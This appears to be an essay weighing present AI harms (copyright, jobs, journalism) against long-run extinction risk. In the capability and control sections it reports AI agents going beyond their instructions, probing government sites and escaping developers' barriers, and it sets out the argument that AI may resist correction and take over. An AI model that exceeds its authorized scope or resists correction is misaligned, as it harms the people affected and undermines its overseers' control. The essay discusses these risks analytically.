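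This case fits the claim about cheap substitutes better than either California case, though the injured party was a large company that had trained its own AI search tool on the same headnotes. ROSS's customers never saw the headnotes, only passages from judgments that anyone may copy, but the court still counted the training against ROSS. However, the court noted that ROSS's tool did not generate text. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, reads the decision as a warning to companies that make chatbots, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the law. A chatbot that answers questions about novels does not compete directly with a novel the way one legal search engine competes with another, so a court could follow the ruling and still excuse OpenAI.

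The next major test is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing about a dozen combined cases that authors and news publishers, including the Authors Guild and the New York Times, brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. The defendants argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. Neither the California decisions nor the ROSS ruling binds Stein.

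The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues in its brief that developers now pay for training data, so anyone who takes it for free deprives the owner of a fee. The argument is partly circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the use needs permission. But these licensing markets do undermine the practical objection that nobody could license text on the scale that training requires.

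### Workers

The Hollywood screenwriters who went on strike in May 2023 had good reason to fear being hired to fix a chatbot's scripts. Under their union's pay scale, writers earn less for a rewrite than for an original screenplay, and whoever wrote the first draft has a strong claim to the credit. Fixing a chatbot's script could therefore cut a writer's pay even if the draft were useless and the writer had to start again.

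The settlement that ended the 148-day strike bars studios from treating AI output as literary or source material, so a writer who works from it is paid and credited as if it did not exist. Studios must also tell writers when material they hand over came from AI, and cannot require writers to use AI. Castor and Gerard had identified a real dispute, and in this case a strong union largely resolved it. Most illustrators, translators and copywriters have no union that could do the same.

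Data labellers are in an even weaker position. Castor and Gerard describe workers who do small, disconnected tasks all day for Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI. One Kenyan worker, whose account the company had suspended for unclear reasons, opened several more and used ChatGPT to finish $10 tasks in minutes, including one that involved rating another chatbot. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that Kenyans who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The AI industry created these jobs, so the complaint is about low pay, distressing material and the lack of any security rather than job losses. In March 2024 Remotasks cut off its workers in Kenya with very little notice.

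The evidence on jobs more generally is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of American workers. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar fall. The comparison allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but can't rule out every other reason for hiring fewer beginners.

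In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) matched a survey of 25,000 Danish workers with official records. They found no significant change in pay or hours up to 2024 and ruled out an average effect of more than 2%. The two results are compatible, because an average over everyone in an occupation can hide a loss among people who have not yet been hired. Freelancers, whom a client can drop without dismissing anyone, were affected early. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in fields exposed to AI on one large platform got 2% fewer jobs and earned about 5% less in the months after ChatGPT appeared. All of these data sets end in 2025 or earlier, and the models have improved a great deal since.

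Companies' own explanations are less reliable evidence. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 for which employers named AI as a reason, under 5% of the 1.2 million announced. An employer may prefer to blame AI because it sounds better to investors than weak sales or too much hiring. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, announced that it would shrink from over 10,000 employees to under 6,000, and credited AI tools. Block's share price jumped. The company had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019, so sceptics said it was undoing its pandemic expansion. Gerard seems to agree, judging by the title of a March 2026 episode, "Block's AI layoffs are fake too".

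That view complicates his wider case. If AI was only an excuse, the workers would have lost their jobs anyway, and AI did not cause their losses. The losses could still count as a harm of AI if the excuse made the cuts possible, for example because investors rewarded cuts they would otherwise have seen as a sign of trouble. People outside the company cannot easily tell which happened.

An AI tool can harm workers even if it can't do their jobs, because a manager may believe that it can or find it useful to say so. The lender Klarna announced in 2024 that its chatbot did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. The eating-disorder charity that turned from its helpline staff to the chatbot Tessa took a similar risk. In such cases customers get worse service until the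 employer discovers its mistake, and the people who lost their jobs may never get them back. A tool can also weaken the bargaining position of workers who keep their jobs. If a translator's clients think that a machine has done most of the work, they will offer less for correcting its draft, even if correcting it takes as long as translating the text from scratch.

Castor and Gerard can argue without contradiction that AI does a job badly and that it harms the people who do that job. But workers may lose more where AI does the job well, and the essays leave that case out because they emphasize failure.

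### Journalism

News organizations face both the false output that troubles courts and the loss of income that musicians fear. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters check about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. That figure includes missing or misleading sources, which affected 31% of answers, though it is often quoted as an error rate. Major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts, affected 20%. The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, and they tested the free versions available in mid-2025, so newer or paid models may well do better. Even so, 20% is a high rate of major accuracy problems for a product that many people use for news.

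AI summaries can reduce publishers' income even when they are accurate. Publishers earn money from advertising and subscriptions when readers visit their sites. If a search engine summarizes an article above the links, readers may not need to visit, and a more accurate summary makes a visit less necessary. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

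Pew did not assign the summaries at random, and Google may show them more often for simple questions that would have led to few clicks anyway. Google disputed Pew's method and said that it still sends websites billions of clicks a day. But visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025, according to data from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in the Reuters Institute's annual forecast for 2026. Other changes to Google's search results probably contributed, and the data do not separate their effects from those of the summaries. Still, this is the best evidence for Castor and Gerard's economic claim, because the summaries draw on the publishers' reporting and answer the same question for the same reader.

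An April 2026 episode of Pivot to AI was about job cuts at the Associated Press, the American news agency. That month the agency offered buyouts to some of its journalists in the United States. It said it was moving from newspapers, which once supplied most of its revenue and now supply about a tenth, to video and sales to technology companies. Two of the largest American newspaper chains, Gannett and McClatchy, had stopped using most of its journalism in 2024. By the agency's account, the cuts followed a decline in newspapers that began long before ChatGPT, and it hopes AI companies will be among the customers that replace them. It had licensed part of its archive to OpenAI in July 2023, a month after Castor and Gerard complained that nobody had asked the authors.

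## Whether present harms matter more than long-run risk

The best reason for dealing with present harms first is that they already have victims. Castor and Gerard argue largely by ridicule, but they could argue more soberly that we know AI invents court cases and that people lose work to it, so we can try a remedy and see whether it helps. Nobody can check in the same way whether a measure against a future machine takeover has reduced the risk. They could add that time and money are limited, and that some of the people who warn of a takeover run or fund the companies that cause the present harms. While legislators work on takeover scenarios, those companies can keep selling their current products without rules.

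People who prioritize existential risk start from how bad and permanent the outcome would be. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out this reasoning in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. It is hard to specify exactly what we want a machine to do, as in the story of King Midas, whose wish turned his food to gold. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running and gains resources, so it may resist correction. If it can also improve itself, it may foresee and defeat any attempt to stop it, and humanity might get only one chance to prevent this. People could also use AI to make biological weapons, even if the AI never resists human control.

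*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), whose author used to direct a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, adds the risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before precautions make sense. It also asks why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The case for taking long-run risk seriously doesn't depend on disaster being close. In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that it "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, says that if AI could match human abilities at any time in the next 30 years, many people should already be working on the problem.

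### The forecasts of 2023

In September 2023 Castor and Gerard wrote that the technology was "running out of steam". That forecast failed.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In October OpenAI had released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model had tried about 4,000 problems and failed at most of them, but each result took on average only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing.

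Progress in hacking has been just as fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike its earlier test networks, this one had no deliberate weak point for a model to find. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the attacker, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do.

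The June 2023 remark that technology was "not within a million miles" of taking over the world is harder to judge. It described the systems of that time, which did not take over anything. But Castor and Gerard based their confidence on the idea that a chatbot is only autocomplete, and later systems developed from those chatbots now prove theorems and break into networks. Takeover may still be far off, but the autocomplete description is not a good reason to think so, because it was no guide to what such systems would be able to do.

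### Capability and control

The models broke into Zero Energy because the testers told them to. A criminal could give the same instruction. That is a serious danger, but a different one from a machine acting against everyone's wishes, which would also require a model to pursue something nobody intended and avoid correction.

Castor and Gerard dismissed the story of the drone that killed its operator partly by asking, "Why would you program your AI that way in the first place?" The worry is that designers would do so unintentionally, by rewarding a system for destroying targets, forgetting to penalize it for harming the operator, and not foreseeing the strategy that results. The question doesn't address this worry, although the drone was imaginary and so isn't evidence that real systems behave this way.

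There is now some evidence from real systems. In September 2026 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models while it reviewed incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that collected public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet, which went beyond their instructions. This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the first followed a cyberattack on the AI startup Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's subsequent security upgrades proved insufficient.

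These incidents are very far from extinction, and the government agencies reported no loss of private data. But they show that systems already in use can exceed their instructions and get past the barriers their developers build, so calling such behavior science fiction is no longer an adequate answer. More capable systems are not necessarily harder to control, however. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope better than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the company's own assessment, and a small rate of disobedience could still matter more in a stronger model.

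A sceptic can accept all this and still think the danger comes from people. Castor and Gerard wrote that the big risk in AI is "human gullibility in the face of lying grifters". In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow says that the problem with nuclear weapons is the weapons themselves rather than any AI in charge of them. He calls military AI an "accountability sink", something commanders can blame for decisions they wanted to make anyway. Swoboda and colleagues accept that reducing human error and malice would prevent many disasters. But they reply that if every failure to foresee a machine's behaviour counts as human error, the claim that the danger comes from people becomes trivially true, and we would still have to study the catastrophic scenarios to learn which errors to avoid.

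### "Fake and sucks"

Many critics of AI deny that their case depends on the technology being weak. The journalist Casey Newton provoked an argument about this in December 2024 with Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided critics into those who think AI is "fake and sucks" and those, including himself, who think it is "real and dangerous". He complained that the dismissive critics kept focusing on what AI could not do as it improved, and pointed out that ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users.

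Events have favoured Newton on capability. But his two labels leave out the view that AI is dangerous because people use it for jobs it does badly. The political scientist Dave Karpf defends this view in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, where he distinguishes technologies that work as intended but have unexpected effects at scale from those that institutions adopt before anyone has fixed their flaws. His example of the second kind is ShotSpotter, a sensor system meant to tell police where someone has fired a gun. Police departments spent millions on it, and a New York audit found that it wasted officers' time. It did harm because cities trusted it. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa fits the same description.

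Paris Marx similarly argues in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that AI can "both suck and be dangerous". Willison (2024) links to a reply by Benjamin Riley, who counts at least nine kinds of AI sceptic. Castor and Gerard's jokes are often dismissive, but they called some machine learning "genuinely useful" in 2023, so they don't fit neatly into Newton's dismissive camp either.

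Molly White, whose log of crypto disasters was a model for Pivot to AI, is a more moderate critic. In *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, she reports that AI helped her with proofreading and routine code, and compares it to an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. But she concludes that the benefits are small compared with the harms, which include energy use, badly paid data work and deepfakes. She also warns that critics who call AI useless will lose readers who have found it useful.

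White's conclusion depends on a comparison, so it needs revising as the tools improve. She wrote that AI could write short functions but not design a whole software project, which is no longer true. But a large benefit to programmers does not compensate an illustrator who has lost her clients. Better AI may also reduce the harm from misplaced trust while increasing the harm from competition and misuse. A hacker who could break into a well-defended company for $168 would threaten hospitals and small firms well before anyone had to worry about extinction.

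### Whether talk of extinction distracts

The distraction argument is a causal claim, and researchers have tested part of it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The participants then rated various risks.

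The doom headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

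One result did point towards distraction: in the second experiment, people who had read the doom headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The reported p-value there implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 0.42.

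The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. Participants could also rate every risk as serious, whereas a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open how distraction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

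Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If so, extinction warnings would be a poor way for a company to distract the public.

The evidence on political priority is patchier. Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported, though one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. They point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California has since passed an AI safety law, SB 53, so concern about catastrophe does sometimes lead to legislation, but these examples don't show that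 it has displaced other laws.

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is a better example for Castor and Gerard, because it focused on extreme risks. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international meeting naturally discusses global problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee later said apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. So at least some politicians agreed with the objection.

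Groups that work on present harms kept their funding during the surge of interest in extinction. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Google searches for most present harms also rose or held steady that year. Searches about copyright increased overall, but after adjusting for general interest in AI, they tended to be lower when more people were searching for existential risk. This evidence doesn't show how much money or attention present harms would have attracted if nobody had mentioned extinction.

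### Who gains from the warnings

In May 2023, Sam Altman told the Senate that large AI providers should be licensed, a policy in which he had an obvious interest. Licensing might make the technology safer, but it might also keep smaller competitors out. Castor and Gerard suspected that keeping them out was his aim, and remarked that nobody took him "at his word" and shut down OpenAI. They made the same charge against the funders behind the Statement on AI Risk.

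Such an interest makes the warning less informative, which is a good reason to look for other evidence. Suppose a chief executive would be 90% likely to warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning attracts investors. Hearing the warning should then leave our estimate of the danger unchanged, even though calling the warning grift can lead people to lower that estimate.

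Geoffrey Hinton has given the same warning. Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, gave up his job at Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company. The statement's signatories also included academics and others with no stake in an AI company. But the number of signatures is weak evidence of agreement, because people with different beliefs could sign a 22-word statement. Castor and Gerard report that the security expert Bruce Schneier signed and then explained that he had meant something milder.

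Swoboda and colleagues add that industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. They cite OpenAI whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that the company used restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. But this allegation could also support Castor and Gerard, because a company might promote a future product as godlike while hiding the faults of its present one.

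By 2026, people with a stake in AI had taken different positions. According to Condon, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, and OpenAI presumably lost time and money by pausing. Sales talk alone does not explain that well, though OpenAI was under pressure after the incidents, and a slowdown that bound everyone would protect the leading companies. President Trump refused to slow AI development. Two investors turned White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had attacked the "doomer" view in 2025, and Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "a distraction". Nick Clegg, then at Meta, had also said that current problems deserved full attention. If a speaker's interest were enough to refute a claim, it would also refute the argument that long-run risk is a distraction, since that argument suits companies that want no limits on advanced models. Castor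 and Gerard opened both their 2023 essays by asking readers for money, but that doesn't make them wrong about Tessa.

### Weighing certain harm against uncertain catastrophe

Even people who agreed about all these facts could rank the problems differently. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and wants to spare as many people as possible from harm. It could multiply the chance that a harm occurs by the number of people affected and the share of the harm that its money would prevent. Every figure below is invented:

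| Problem | Chance of harm | People affected | Share prevented | Expected number spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms | 100% | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Extinction | 1% | 8 billion | 0.01% | 8,000 |
| Extinction, if harder to prevent | 1% | 8 billion | 0.0001% | 80 |
| Extinction, if less likely | 0.01% | 8 billion | 0.01% | 80 |

Whether extinction risk outweighs present harms depends on numbers that nobody can measure. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, if AI reached human level. That figure is an opinion about an event with no precedent, and estimates of how much a grant would reduce the danger rest on even less evidence.

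The table also counts a lost job the same as a death. If a death counts as 100 times worse than the average present harm, all three extinction rows outweigh present harms. Including future generations makes the gap much larger. Doctorow mocks longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, for thinking about 10<sup>53</sup> artificial people who may never exist. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving that many lives would outweigh every harm in the world today.

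Some people conclude that a method must be faulty if an invented number can outweigh everything we know. Others object on grounds of justice that a person injured by a company has a claim against it, and that a larger danger elsewhere doesn't weaken that claim. The usual defence of the calculation is that the foundation has to spend its money on something, so refusing to compare the options only hides the choice. The case for working on extinction also doesn't depend on the 10<sup>53</sup> figure, because eight billion living people are enough to make a small risk important.

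Some policies would help with both present harms and long-run risk, and solving one problem may help with the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society full of convincing false information might respond badly to a pandemic.

The most obvious shared policy is testing before release, which is Castor and Gerard's own rule. A test of the altered Tessa with a few realistic questions could have caught its diet advice, and the Zero Energy test gave defenders early notice of what the new models can do. A duty to report incidents would also help. Courts learned about invented citations largely because judges wrote them down and Damien Charlotin collected them, while the public depends mostly on AI companies to disclose when their agents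 exceed instructions. Liability works better for ordinary harms than for catastrophes. It made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake, but nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and even a smaller catastrophe could cost more than a company owns. Liability could still make developers more careful about the accidents that come before a catastrophe.

These policies do not remove every conflict. Swoboda and colleagues note that cleaning biased material out of training data may help people now but do nothing to prevent a takeover. Inspectors who spend their time on the most advanced models have less time for software that screens tenants. A law focused on the largest models would not have covered Tessa. When Newsom vetoed the California bill, he objected that it had this focus and overlooked smaller models that could be just as dangerous.
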